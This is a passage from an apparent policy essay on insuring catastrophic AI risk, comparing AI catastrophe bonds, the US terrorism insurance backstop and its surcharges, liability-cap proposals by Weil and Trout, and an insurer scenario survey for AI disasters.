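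The risk of extinction would hardly affect the price of an AI catastrophe bond. Investors would lose everything in an extinction whether they held that bond or a government bond, so they have no reason to demand a higher return for that risk. The bonds could make extinction less likely only if the precautions that improved a developer's index score also helped prevent it.

### What terrorism insurance leaves unpriced

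Under the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and above a certain threshold the government pays most of the remaining losses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). If the industry's total insured losses are below limits set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums.

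Those surcharges spread the cost among policyholders regardless of how careful each one was. Suppose the government paid $1.2 billion after an AI disaster and recovered it through a surcharge on $400 billion of commercial premiums. The surcharge would be 0.3%, so the illustrative developer would owe an extra $240,000 on its $80 million premium. Bakeries and hotels would pay the same rate, even if the developer had caused the disaster. Like flat-fee federal reinsurance, this kind of backstop limits insurers' losses but doesn't reward a developer for being careful.

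Weil rejects limits on liability for a similar reason. He argues that the nuclear system, which caps what operators owe, makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses themselves or through private insurers, since nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier AI safe. Trout's proposal is closer to the nuclear model, since it would cap developers' liability and use the indemnity fee for the risks that no insurer could cover.

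Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in the data that the terrorism program collects. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had an estimated loss of more than $240 billion.

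They propose a similar exercise for AI, which seems worth its small cost. Insurers have little experience of AI disasters, but they know what a long power cut or a failed cloud provider does to their customers. Their answers could replace the $1 trillion in the examples above with a better-founded estimate, and could show how one accident would lead to claims under many policies. The answers wouldn't show whether the accident had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance, or which developer was most likely to cause it.
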